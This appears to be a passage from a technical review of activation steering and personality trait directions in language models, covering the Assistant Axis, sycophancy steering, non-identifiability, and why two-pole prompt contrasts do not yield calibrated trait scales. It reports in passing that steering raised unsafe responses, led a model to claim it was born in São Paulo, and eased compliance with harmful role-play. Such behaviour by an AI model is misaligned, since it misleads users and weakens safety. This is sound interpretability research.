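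Side effects are easier to handle if they add up when directions are combined. Feng and colleagues tested this by steering toward "inventive" and "nervous" together. Alone, the inventive direction raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the nervous direction by 7.7. Adding both increases to the unsteered score of 2.8 gives 11.2, exactly the score they measured for the combination. Inventiveness and nervousness were also within a point of their scores under separate steering. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one pair of directions at one strength, and the pair was chosen because the two overlap little.

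Their directions also work well one at a time. On PersonalityBench, a set of about 90 situational questions per trait, steering with a single direction scored 9.60 out of 10 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning, which retrains the model. But steering can have other side effects that Big Five scores don't show. On a test of harmful requests, the unsteered Qwen model gave unsafe responses 25.3% of the time. Steering toward "inventive" raised this to 29.8%, and steering toward "consistent" lowered it to 20.5%.

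Adding directions assumes that a combined character is the sum of its traits. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* tests this by extracting a direction for the combination and trying to rebuild it from the directions for the single traits. The traits come from Carl Jung's typology, which has four functions (thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition), each in an introverted and an extraverted form. Modern psychologists dispute the typology, but the study uses it only as a list of tendencies.

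A large Llama model wrote self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, from King Claudius to Aladdin. Smaller models then played these characters and filled in a questionnaire on the eight functions. The direction for a single function is the average activation of the ten highest-scoring characters minus that of the ten lowest. For a combination, such as introverted thinking with extraverted intuition, the researchers ranked the characters by the sum of both scores and subtracted in the same way. They then looked for the weights that best satisfy

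*v*₁₂ ≈ *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂

where *v*₁₂ is the direction for the combination, scaled to length 1. The length of the part that remains, the residual, is 0 if the single directions reproduce the combination completely and 1 if they reproduce none of it. These are the averages over twelve combinations:

| Directions used to rebuild the combination | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
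| The two matching functions | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated functions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Baseline with random noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The squared lengths of perpendicular components add up, so a residual of 0.38 means that the matching functions account for 1 − 0.38² = 86% of the combination's squared length. Unrelated functions still account for 1 − 0.77² = 41%, so all these directions must have a lot in common. Comparing the match only with random noise would have made it look more specific than it is.

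The residual also varied by combination. It was 0.05 to 0.24 for introverted intuition with extraverted thinking, and 0.60 to 0.68 for introverted sensing with extraverted intuition. Some of the residual may be noise, because each average covers only ten characters. The study didn't test whether the rebuilt directions steer as well as the originals, and for calibration that matters more than their geometry.

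### The Assistant Axis

The role experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests what many trait directions might have in common. They used five system prompts per role, which gave 1,200 responses for each role and model. They averaged activations separately for responses that fully played the role and responses that only partly did, and dropped any group with fewer than ten responses. This left 377 to 463 vectors per model.

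In a principal component analysis of these vectors, 4 to 19 components were enough to explain 70% of the variation. The roles fell in almost the same order along the first component in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. On a scale where the most extreme roles on each component are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was 0.03 from the nearest end of the first component, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine. The first component therefore seems to capture how much a persona resembles the default Assistant.

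Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Steering away from the Assistant made models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was asked where it came from while playing an economist, it normally said it was a language model developed in China, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering toward the Assistant made the models less likely to comply with prompts asking them to play a character who would help with something harmful.

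Movement along this axis is easy to mistake for a change in one specific trait. The default Assistant is calm, methodical and conscientious, so a direction for conscientiousness may point partly toward the Assistant. Steering along it could then strengthen the whole Assistant persona, which would raise calmness and politeness along with the conscientiousness score. When Lu and colleagues steered base models, which haven't yet had chat training, toward the Assistant, the models described themselves as more friendly, kind and helpful. Someone who had scored only agreeableness might have called this an agreeableness direction. The axis may also explain some of the overlap between "calm" and "dependable" in Feng and colleagues' study, since the unsteered Qwen model already scored 96 and 94 on these traits.

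One can check for this by computing the cosine between a trait direction and the Assistant Axis, subtracting the part that lies along the axis, and steering with the remainder. If the trait score no longer rises, the original effect probably came from the Assistant persona. If it still rises, the trait may be separate, but Bhandari and colleagues' results are a reason to measure the side effects again.

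The axis can affect readings even without steering. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and found that models stayed close to the Assistant persona during coding and writing tasks but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A calmness reading could therefore fall during a therapy-like conversation because the Assistant persona as a whole is weakening.

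To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the projection onto the axis. With a minimum of 5, the intervention adds 2 to a projection of 3 and leaves a projection of 7 unchanged. They took the minimum from the distribution of projections in 912,000 responses and applied it at several layers. This cut harmful responses to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability tests. The method needs only a threshold, which is much easier to set than a full scale.

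### Random vectors and new questions

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction disrupts it, and that disruption alone can change a trait score. Researchers can measure this effect by adding random vectors of the same length as the trait vector, at the same strength. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used ten random vectors as controls when testing whether directions for general roles can reduce sycophancy.

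They took the directions for Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge from Lu and colleagues' collection. These were not extracted with sycophancy in mind. For comparison, they used contrastive activation addition to build a direction from about 2,000 questions, each with a sycophantic and an honest answer. The test had 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which agrees with the user. They asked each question with the answers in both orders because Gemma strongly preferred option A.

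The sycophancy measure was the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other answer. It started at 1.01 in Gemma 2 27B and 3.00 in Qwen 3 32B. Steering changed it as follows:

| Direction | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted sycophancy direction, subtracted | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
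| Ten random vectors, mean (standard deviation) | −0.15 (0.15) | −0.76 (0.91) |

The three roles achieved 68% of the targeted direction's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The Gemma result is more convincing because the random vectors had very little effect there. In Qwen, the random vectors reduced sycophancy by 0.76 on average, and their effects varied so much that those of the roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger. Part of the effect of both the roles and the targeted direction in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in general.

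The roles' directions all had cosines below 0.17 in absolute value with the targeted direction. Two directions can therefore be nearly at right angles and still have similar effects on a trait. The Assistant Axis also reduced sycophancy in Qwen by 2.41, more than the targeted direction did, but in Gemma it reduced it by only 0.38.

Role names were an unreliable guide to how steering would affect sycophancy. Steering toward agreeable-sounding roles such as Peacekeeper and Collaborator didn't reliably increase it. Steering toward Scientist and Contrarian reduced it in Gemma, but in Qwen, steering away from those roles reduced it.

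A model could also become less sycophantic by contradicting everything. In a small test of this possibility, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims, and it still answered all 16 correctly when they steered it toward Skeptic or Judge.

Testing on new questions is important because researchers usually try several strengths and keep the best one. If they report its result on the same questions they used to choose it, the result will look better than it should. Kelkar and colleagues chose the strength on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. They repeated this with different splits, so a few test questions had also helped to set the strength, but 85% to 88% of the test questions in each split were new.

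The new questions should also be of different types, because a direction that works on multiple-choice questions about philosophy may have little effect in an ordinary conversation. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* reports that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode steering, so a test with only neutral prompts can make a direction seem more reliable than it is.

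### Different vectors with the same effect

The sensitivity vector *g* helps explain how such different directions can have similar effects. Suppose a sycophancy score has the sensitivity *g* = (2, 0), so it depends only on the first entry of the activation. Adding either (2, 1) or (2, −3) to the activation raises the score by 2 × 2 = 4, although the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.12. A steering vector's effect on this score stays the same if we add any vector at right angles to *g*. When activations have 4,096 entries, there are 4,095 independent directions at right angles to *g*.

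This problem is called non-identifiability, meaning that the effect of steering doesn't identify a unique vector. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue on general theoretical grounds that the problem exists and test for it on five traits in two models. They added components at right angles to the steering vectors, tried other extraction methods and varied the prompts. Very different vectors changed the behavior in the same way, so none of these tests identified a single correct vector. They conclude that successful steering alone doesn't show that a vector represents a particular concept.

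The toy example has only one score and assumes pushes small enough that the score responds linearly. Each additional trait or prompt has its own *g*, and a substitute vector would have to match the original on all of them. A table of side effects can therefore distinguish vectors that look identical on one trait. But varying the prompts was not enough to identify a unique vector in Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments, and they leave open whether extra assumptions, such as sparsity, could do so.

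Researchers can still calibrate steering under these conditions. If a vector reliably changes the sycophancy score, they can measure its response curve without knowing whether it is the model's "true" sycophancy direction. Readings, however, depend on which vector they choose. In the toy example, the activation (1, 1) has a projection of 3 / √5 = 1.34 onto (2, 1) but −1 / √13 = −0.28 onto (2, −3). The two vectors steer the score equally well but give readings with opposite signs, so researchers can't use a response curve for steering to interpret projections.

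### When detection and control point opposite ways

A direction can detect a trait very well and yet weaken that trait when added to the model's activations. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such directions in the outputs of individual attention heads. They computed the usual mean differences for five concepts, including truthfulness, refusal and wealth-seeking, in three models. They measured detection by the probability that a text with the concept has a higher projection onto the direction than a text without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

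One direction for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.97 on this measure, but adding it made the model less likely to choose wealth-seeking answers, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This pattern was consistent across steering strengths. Torop and colleagues deliberately searched for inverted directions like this one and selected three for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, so we can't use the total of 45 to estimate how common inversion is. The results also concern single heads, and directions in the residual stream may behave differently.

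When Torop and colleagues steered a head with an inverted direction, activations in later heads shifted as if the concept were absent. This happened before the model had written anything, so a test for inverted directions doesn't need generated text. The test steers a head, measures the average shift in later heads that detect the concept, and reverses the direction if the shift is negative. It distinguished inverted from normal directions with 82% accuracy.

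They then applied it to inference-time intervention, which steers the attention heads that best detect a concept. Reversing the suspicious directions improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. For a single trait direction, it is simpler to steer both ways and see which way the score moves.

### Steering several traits at once

To steer two traits together, researchers usually add both directions:

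*h*′ = *h* + *α*₁*v*₁ + *α*₂*v*₂

Adding two directions of length 1, each at strength 1, gives a total push of length √2, or about 1.41, if they are at right angles. If their cosine is 0.75, as for "calm" and "dependable", the length is √(2 + 2 × 0.75), or about 1.87. Overlapping traits produce a stronger push than traits at right angles, so the text may lose coherence at lower strengths.

A table of side effects can help to choose the strengths. Suppose someone wants to raise extraversion by 2 points in Llama without changing agreeableness. Let one unit be the full change from downward to upward steering in Bhandari and colleagues' table, and suppose the effects are proportional and add up. The strengths *a* for extraversion and *b* for agreeableness must then satisfy

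- extraversion: 3.00*a* + 2.44*b* = 2
- agreeableness: 1.25*a* + 3.67*b* = 0

The solution is *a* = 0.92 and *b* = −0.31, which means steering toward extraversion and slightly away from agreeableness to cancel the side effect. Real effects won't be exactly proportional, so the result still needs testing.

Traits also differ in how much steering can increase them. Zeng and colleagues found that the outcome of steering two traits together depends on whether the model shows them by default. In Qwen3-8B, steering raised the score for hyperbole by 42 points on average but did not raise the score for respectfulness, which the model shows without steering.

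Feng and colleagues built a system that chooses the combination separately for each reply. The model reads the conversation and predicts a strength between −2 and 2 for each Big Five trait. The system ignores strengths below 0.5 in size and adds the remaining directions together. In one test, a food-truck owner gets an invitation to join a trade association in the middle of a rush. The unsteered model thanked the association and made a tidy case for postponing, while the steered one complained about a broken generator and said it was "swamped". Across 800 such situations, a judge preferred the steered answers 73% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. These comparisons show that the steered answers fit the characters better, but not that a predicted strength of 1.5 produces a known amount of any trait. (*Persona Cartography* combines traits in a similar way by adding small sets of trained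 weights to a model instead of changing its activations.)

Plain addition has another problem when the pushes are at different layers. A push for extraversion at an early layer changes the activations that reach a later layer, but the agreeableness direction used there was extracted from unsteered text. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues address this in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*. They train a logistic probe for the first trait, then train the second probe on a mixture of unsteered activations and activations steered along the first probe's direction at random strengths. They train the third probe on activations steered along the first two directions, and so on.

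The probe calculation from the previous section shows why this reduces interference. Suppose the two ends of agreeableness differ by (2, 1), and both entries have a variance of 1. Dividing each difference by its variance gives the direction (2, 1). If the extraversion push then acts on the first entry at random strengths and raises that entry's variance to 10, the same calculation gives (2 / 10, 1 / 1) = (0.2, 1). The new direction is almost at right angles to the extraversion push, because the probe gives less weight to an entry that varies for other reasons.

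This makes the probe less accurate if the first entry is important for agreeableness, since the probe now gives that entry little weight. The result also depends on the order of the traits, because each probe is constrained only by the earlier ones.

For each trait, Hoppe and colleagues choose the layer where its two ends separate best, measured by the squared distance between their mean projections divided by the sum of the projections' variances. This is a criterion for detection, so Torop and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. But Hoppe and colleagues also checked the effect on the model's answers, and for the three traits they plotted, the score rose steadily with steering strength.

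They also set limits for each slider. The lower limit is the smallest strength that produces a statistically significant change in the trait. The upper limit is the strength that gives the highest trait score before perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model, rises by 50% or performance on standard tests falls by 25%. Setting a slider halfway between these limits doesn't necessarily produce half of the trait.

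The main test was to steer Llama-3-8B toward high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism while keeping the other two traits neutral. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to a personality questionnaire. The sliders moved all three traits in the intended directions, whereas a model trained on preferences for the same purpose hardly differed from the original. Adding separately trained probes made the text incoherent before the traits had changed much. But the answers were at most 20 tokens long, so the test doesn't show whether the model can keep up such a personality for a whole conversation.

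## Why two opposite prompts give no calibrated scale

Suppose a direction for sycophancy has passed these tests, and steering along it makes a model more flattering and changes little else. A researcher who steers at a strength of 0.5 still can't tell whether the answers will be slightly flattering, about half as flattering as they can get, or close to the maximum. The two prompts used to extract the direction don't determine the scale's unit, zero or shape, and the unknown shape is the biggest problem.

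### The unit depends on the prompts

If *v* keeps its original length, a strength of 1 is the gap between the average activations under the two prompts. In the toy example, flattering answers averaged (3, 1) and blunt ones (1, 0), so *v* was (2, 1). Suppose another researcher replaces the flattering prompt with a milder one, such as "agree with the user where you reasonably can", and the answers average (2, 0.5). The direction is now

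(2, 0.5) − (1, 0) = (1, 0.5)

which is half as long. A strength of 1 produces the same push as a strength of 0.5 did before, in the same model and for the same trait.

With real prompts, the direction can change along with the length. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages, using translations of the same prompts and questions. The axis was 23.17 long in English and 28.25 in Chinese, so a strength of 1 would push 22% further in Chinese. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while two separate English extractions had a cosine of 0.969. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the model has somewhat different Assistant personas in different languages. Whether or not they are right, a strength of 1 adds a different vector in each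 language.

In the toy example, scaling every direction to length 1 makes the strong and mild prompts give the same direction, (0.89, 0.45). A strength of 1 is then a fixed distance in activation space, unrelated to how much flattery either prompt produces.

The same distance can also be a large push at one layer and a small one at another. If a push is 4 units long and the activations are 20 units long at an early layer and 80 at a late one, its relative strength is 20% at the early layer and 5% at the late one. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore measures strength relative to the typical length of the activations, as Lu and colleagues do. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measures it relative to each token's activation and tries pushes from 0% to 100% of that activation's length.

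Relative strength makes the sizes of pushes comparable, but equal pushes can still affect behavior very differently. Raj steered seven behaviors at a relative strength of 20% and measured how much each push changed the other six. The probability of choosing the matching answer changed by an average of about 3.6 percentage points at one depth and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other six depths. The effect of a given setting also differs between traits. In one experiment by Jin and colleagues, a requested score of 60 required a setting of 0.61 for hallucination and 1.22 for evil in the same model.

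### Zero strength is not zero trait

An unsteered model already has a personality. Zeng and colleagues call a trait "natural" if the unsteered model scores at least 70 out of 100 on it and strong steering adds no more than 10 points. Of their 53 traits, 24 were natural in Qwen3-8B and 29 in gpt-oss-20b, including all nine that describe how a model carries out tasks, such as resourcefulness. For these traits, a steering strength of zero already puts the model near the top of the scale.

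For other traits it is somewhere in between. Raj had a judge rate free-form answers from four models on a scale from 0 to 4. The mean sycophancy score was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. The hallucination score was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so a negative strength did not produce less of the trait than zero strength.

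Projections have a different zero, which is also set by convention. A projection of 0 can correspond to any amount of the trait, as explained in the discussion of ablation. Researchers who want to sort activations into two groups often move the zero to the midpoint between the poles, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does with a mean-difference probe. Activations above the midpoint count as having the concept, and those below it as lacking it.

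The midpoint also depends on the prompts. In the toy example, blunt answers have an average projection of 0.89 and flattering answers 3.13, so the midpoint is 2.01. With the milder prompt, the flattering average falls to 2.01 and the midpoint to 1.45. An answer with a projection of 1.8 therefore counts as blunt with the original pair of prompts and as flattering with the milder pair.

The minimum that Lu and colleagues set for projections onto the Assistant Axis has this problem in other languages because it comes from English conversations. Yoo and colleagues found that the average projection of the ordinary, unprompted Assistant was above this minimum in English but below it in all 30 other languages they tested. Enforcing the minimum would therefore leave the average English state unchanged but alter the average state in each of the other languages.

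### Three curves through two points

An arbitrary unit and zero are tolerable as long as everyone knows what they are. The shape of the scale is harder to deal with. Let *t* be the position of an activation along the direction, with *t* = 0 at the average for the suppressing prompt and *t* = 1 at the average for the eliciting prompt. Suppose the judge gives answers at these two positions mean trait scores of 10 and 90. Each of the following curves passes through both points exactly:

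- straight line: 10 + 80*t*
- late rise: 10 + 80*t*⁴
- early rise: 10 + 80(1 − (1 − *t*)⁴)

Between the poles, they differ enormously:

| Position *t* | Straight line | Late rise | Early rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 10.3 | 64.7 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 15 | 85 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 35.3 | 89.7 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Halfway between the poles, the answers could be almost as blunt as under the suppressing prompt or almost as flattering as under the eliciting one. A score of 50 would require *t* = 0.5 on the straight line, 0.84 on the late-rising curve and 0.16 on the early-rising one.

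With only the two pole scores, we can't tell these curves apart. A straight line has two unknowns, its starting height and its slope. If we measure the trait score at *k* levels, two of the scores determine the line and we can use the other *k* − 2 to check it. In the three-level case, if the middle level in the example had a score of 15, the line would miss it by 35 points and we would know the line was wrong. With only two levels, there is no score left to check the line, so it always fits perfectly.

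A thousand answers per pole would make the scores of 10 and 90 more precise, but would still give only two levels. The individual answers vary in how flattering they are, and one could fit a direction to their graded scores, but taking the mean at each pole discards that information.

The straight line must fail somewhere outside the poles, because it predicts a score of 170 at *t* = 2 and the scale ends at 100. Many experiments go beyond *t* = 1, since they use strengths of 2 or more with directions that keep their original length.

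A straight line may still be a good approximation between the poles. Feng and colleagues steered at several multiples of each direction and gave the model a personality questionnaire each time. According to Lambert, a line fitted the scores well for nine of the ten directions (*R*² above 0.94). The exception was "dependable", which leveled off, perhaps because the model was already so conscientious. Both findings depended on testing intermediate strengths.

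### What a classifier's probability means

A logistic probe seems to offer a way out, since it converts its weighted sum *z* = *w* · *h* + *b* (with weights *w* and a constant *b*) into a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The probe learned to predict which of two prompts produced an answer, so *p* = 0.9 is its estimate of the chance that the answer came from the flattering prompt, not a measure of how sycophantic the answer is. A mildly sycophantic answer can still get a high *p*, just as a doctor can be 99% sure that a patient has a fever even when the fever is mild.

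Suppose the positions *t* of blunt answers follow a bell curve around 0, those of flattering answers follow one around 1, and both have a standard deviation of *s*. With equal numbers of each, the best probe has

*z* = (*t* − 0.5) / *s*²

If *s* is 0.2, an answer at *t* = 0.6 has *z* = 2.5 and a probability of 92%. At *t* = 0.7 the probability is 99.3%, which leaves less than one percentage point for the range from there to the flattering pole. If the answers under each prompt are more alike, so that *s* is 0.1, the same answer at 0.6 gets a probability of 99.995%, even though it is no more flattering than before.

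The zero point also depends on the mix of examples. With twice as many flattering answers as blunt ones in the training data, the probability at the midpoint is 67% instead of 50%. Researchers usually avoid this by using equal numbers, but that choice is also a convention.

Using *z* itself avoids the crowding near 0 and 1, because *z* rises in proportion to the projection onto *w*. However, its unit depends on the length of *w*, which the data often don't determine. An activation may have 4,096 entries, while a typical extraction keeps about 200 answers per pole. With so many more entries than answers, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even with randomly assigned labels.

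When the groups are perfectly separable, larger weights always fit better. The training loss for an answer on the correct side of the boundary is ln(1 + e^(−*m*)), where *m* is the size of *z*. At *m* = 2 the loss is 0.127. Doubling all the weights raises *m* to 4 and lowers the loss to 0.018, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.0003. The loss approaches zero without reaching it, so no finite length of the weight vector minimizes it.

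*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that in this situation the direction of the weights converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between the groups, while their length keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Researchers normally stop the growth with a penalty on large weights or a cap on their length. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) shows that gradually loosening the cap leads to the same final direction as training for longer. The direction therefore reflects the data, but the length depends on the penalty, the cap or when training stopped, so a *z* of 5 could have been 10 with a weaker penalty.

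Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) had this problem with an image model in *Probing the Probes*. For each of 148 concepts, such as "dog" and "building", they trained an unregularized probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it. All 148 training sets were perfectly separable, so the researchers used only the direction of the weights and ignored their length.

They also found that a probe can classify accurately without measuring its intended concept. For each concept, they collected false positives, such as pictures without a horse that the "horse" probe accepted, and trained a second probe with these as its positive examples. Although the positive examples included no real instances of the concept, these second probes averaged 74% accuracy on new images, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. Language models may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to treat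 a probe's accuracy as evidence that it measures the intended trait, let alone how much of the trait is present.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Psychologists have long had to deal with numbers whose unit and zero are uncertain. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information. The simplest kind, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts. The other three are relevant to traits:

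| Scale | What one can compare | Changes that do no harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | More or less | Any that preserve the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Differences | *x*′ = *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Differences and ratios | *x*′ = *ax*, with *a* > 0 | Length |

Celsius works well even though its unit and zero are arbitrary. It converts to Fahrenheit by a formula of the form *ax* + *b*, and a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as one from 20 to 30, although 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. If an arbitrary unit and zero were the only problems with a two-pole contrast, it would give a scale like Celsius, and researchers would only have to agree on standard prompts.

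The unknown shape of the curve rules out a calibrated scale, because equal steps along the direction may not be equal steps in the trait. On the straight line, moving from *t* = 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 20 points each time. On the late-rising curve, the first step adds 4.7 points and the second 20.3, and on the early-rising curve these gains are reversed. All three curves put the answers in the same order, so they give the same ordinal scale but different interval scales.

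A projection is an interval scale for distance in activation space, but at best an ordinal scale for sycophancy. Even the order is partly an assumption, because the contrast only establishes that one group of answers is more flattering than the other. The curve 10 + 80*t* + 160*t*(1 − *t*) also passes through 10 and 90 at the two poles, but it reaches 100 at *t* = 0.75 and then falls, so an answer at 0.75 would be more flattering than one at the flattering pole. Raj's hallucination scores, which rose in both directions, are a real case in which the order did not hold.

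A ratio scale is even harder to justify. A strength of 2 is twice as large a push as a strength of 1, but the contrast between the two prompts gives no basis for calling the result twice as sycophantic.

The same question applies to the judge's scores, since an increase from 20 to 40 may not be the same increase in flattery as one from 60 to 80. Stevens classed scales of personality traits as ordinal. Strictly speaking, one shouldn't average ordinal scores, though he accepted that doing so often gives useful results. But he called linear interpolation between points on an ordinal scale "wholly out of bounds", because it assumes equal intervals, the property that is in doubt.

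### Interpolating between two poles

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) is the most careful attempt to get a scale from two poles, using linear interpolation. Its method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation, is meant to measure a model's ordinary Big Five traits without the large changes in score that come from rewording a questionnaire.

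The model answers a set of questions under three prompts, one that elicits the trait, one that suppresses it and a neutral one. GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers under the first two, which gives the pole scores *s*⁺ and *s*⁻. It doesn't score the neutral answers. Their position comes from the activations instead. Let *v* be the usual mean difference between the poles and *n* the average neutral activation minus the average for the suppressing prompt. The projection coefficient is

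*c* = (*n* · *v*) / (*v* · *v*)

This is the neutral answers' position *t*. If the coefficient is below 0 or above 1, the method sets it to 0 or 1, so a model can never score outside its own poles. The estimated trait score is

*ŝ* = *s*⁻ + *c*(*s*⁺ − *s*⁻)

In the toy example, suppose the neutral answers average (1.5, 0.2). Then *n* = (1.5, 0.2) − (1, 0) = (0.5, 0.2), and

*c* = (0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) / (2² + 1²) = 1.2 / 5 = 0.24

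With pole scores of 10 and 90, the estimate is 10 + 0.24 × 80 = 29.2.

The method handles the unit and the zero sensibly. Multiplying all activations by 10 wouldn't change the coefficient, and the two pole scores put the result in the judge's points. But the method still assumes that the score rises linearly between the poles. For a coefficient of 0.3, interpolation gives 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 34 whichever curve is correct, while the score would be about 11 on the late-rising curve (10 + 80 × 0.3⁴) and about 71 on the early-rising curve (10 + 80 × (1 − 0.7⁴)).

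Ma and colleagues support the straight line with a theory. Its central assumption is that the score responds linearly to small changes in the activation:

*g*(*h* + *δ*) = *g*(*h*) + *a*(*δ* · *μ*) + *ε*

Here *g* is a score function for the trait, *δ* is the change, *μ* is the trait direction scaled to length 1, and *a* is a positive constant. The error *ε* is at most a constant *C* times the squared length of *δ*. The assumption covers only changes up to a certain length.

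This assumption is mild, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, as all three example curves do between the poles. But interpolation draws one line across the whole gap between an actively suppressed trait and an actively elicited one, and the assumption doesn't guarantee that this gap is short enough. The error bound grows with the square of the distance, so if it allows an error of 2 points over a quarter of the gap, it allows 4² × 2 = 32 points over the full gap.

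Changing the strength of the eliciting prompt would be a practical test. Suppose a milder prompt puts the upper pole at the old *t* = 0.5. The neutral answers, at 0.3, are now 60% of the way to it. The pole's score also changes, to 50, 15 or 85 depending on the curve:

| Curve | True score | Estimate with the strong prompt | Estimate with the mild prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 34 | 34 | 34 |
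| Late rise | 11 | 34 | 13 |
| Early rise | 71 | 34 | 55 |

The estimate is independent of the prompt only if the line is straight. If switching to a milder prompt changed the estimate a lot, that would show that the line bends, because the milder prompt effectively adds a third level.

Ma and colleagues ran a slightly similar test when they replaced the English prompts for Qwen2.5-7B with Chinese ones. The pole scores changed by up to 5.5 points, while the estimates changed by less than 0.4. For extraversion, the poles went from 15.0 and 75.5 to 20.5 and 74.0, while the estimate went from 42.90 to 42.54. A straight line would produce this kind of agreement, so the result supports it. But the pole scores hardly moved, and switching languages changes much more about the activations than just the strength of the prompt.

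### Stable scores and accurate scores

In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues measured how much the scores vary when the prompts change, using ten sets of prompts for each of three models. In one version they replaced the questions with others about the same trait, and in another they reworded the instructions. They compared interpolation with two standard questionnaires and with the judge's direct scores for open-ended answers.

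Interpolation had the smallest standard deviation for every trait and model. These are some of the results with different questions:

| Model and trait | Direct judge score | Interpolated score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, extraversion | 58.82 ± 15.31 | 42.89 ± 2.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreeableness | 93.31 ± 0.69 | 93.39 ± 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B, conscientiousness | 97.68 ± 1.88 | 86.58 ± 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B, neuroticism | 12.06 ± 3.10 | 32.07 ± 1.13 |
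| Mistral-7B, extraversion | 36.98 ± 24.86 | 60.15 ± 5.89 |

Direct scores for extraversion vary by 15 or 25 points with the choice of questions, which makes them hardly usable. Interpolation reduces the variation to between 2 and 6 points. The questionnaires were often unstable too. For example, Qwen's neuroticism score had a standard deviation of 18.1 on the shorter one.

Some of the stability comes from the formula. These are the pole scores for Qwen with English prompts:

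| Trait | Suppressing prompt | Eliciting prompt | Interpolated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 69.5 | 98.0 | 83.35 |
| Conscientiousness | 74.0 | 99.0 | 87.55 |
| Extraversion | 15.0 | 75.5 | 42.90 |
| Agreeableness | 80.5 | 98.5 | 93.40 |
| Neuroticism | 14.0 | 64.5 | 36.60 |

The prompt that was supposed to suppress agreeableness still produced answers with a score of 80.5. With these poles, the interpolated score has to lie between 80.5 and 98.5 whatever the activations are, and a change of 0.1 in the coefficient moves it by only 1.8 points. For extraversion, the same change moves it by 6.1 points. An estimate confined to a narrow range will be stable even if the coefficient is not. (In the extreme case, a method that always returned 50 would have a standard deviation of zero.)

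The wording of the prompts also affects the direction. Across reworded prompts, the directions had an average pairwise cosine of 0.92 for agreeableness and 0.79 for extraversion, the trait whose interpolated scores varied most.

Stability under rewording is useful, but it doesn't make a score accurate, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read five kilograms too high. The direct and interpolated scores come from the same judge on the same 100-point scale, yet they differ by 20 points for Llama's neuroticism, far more than either varies between prompt sets. They can't both accurately measure how neurotic the model's ordinary answers are.

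For neuroticism, the interpolated score was 8 to 20 points higher than the direct one in all three models. A late-rising curve would explain this. In Qwen, the neutral activations were about 45% of the way from the low pole to the high pole, while the direct score was only about 29% of the way. The gap could also come from something else, such as differences between the neutral prompt and the prompts behind the direct scores, so it doesn't prove that the curve bends. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that interpolation recovers the judge's score.

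Ma and colleagues argue that their scores are valid because they correlate with those from other methods. The correlations with the direct scores are 0.948 for Qwen and 0.990 for Llama. Each is based on only five points, one per Big Five trait, and high agreeableness combined with low neuroticism is enough to make such a correlation large. More importantly, a correlation doesn't depend on the scale's unit or zero. Adding 20 points to every interpolated score, or halving them all, would leave it unchanged. Llama's correlation is 0.990 even though the two methods differ by 20 points on neuroticism and rank its traits differently. Conscientiousness comes first in the direct scores and third in the interpolated ones.

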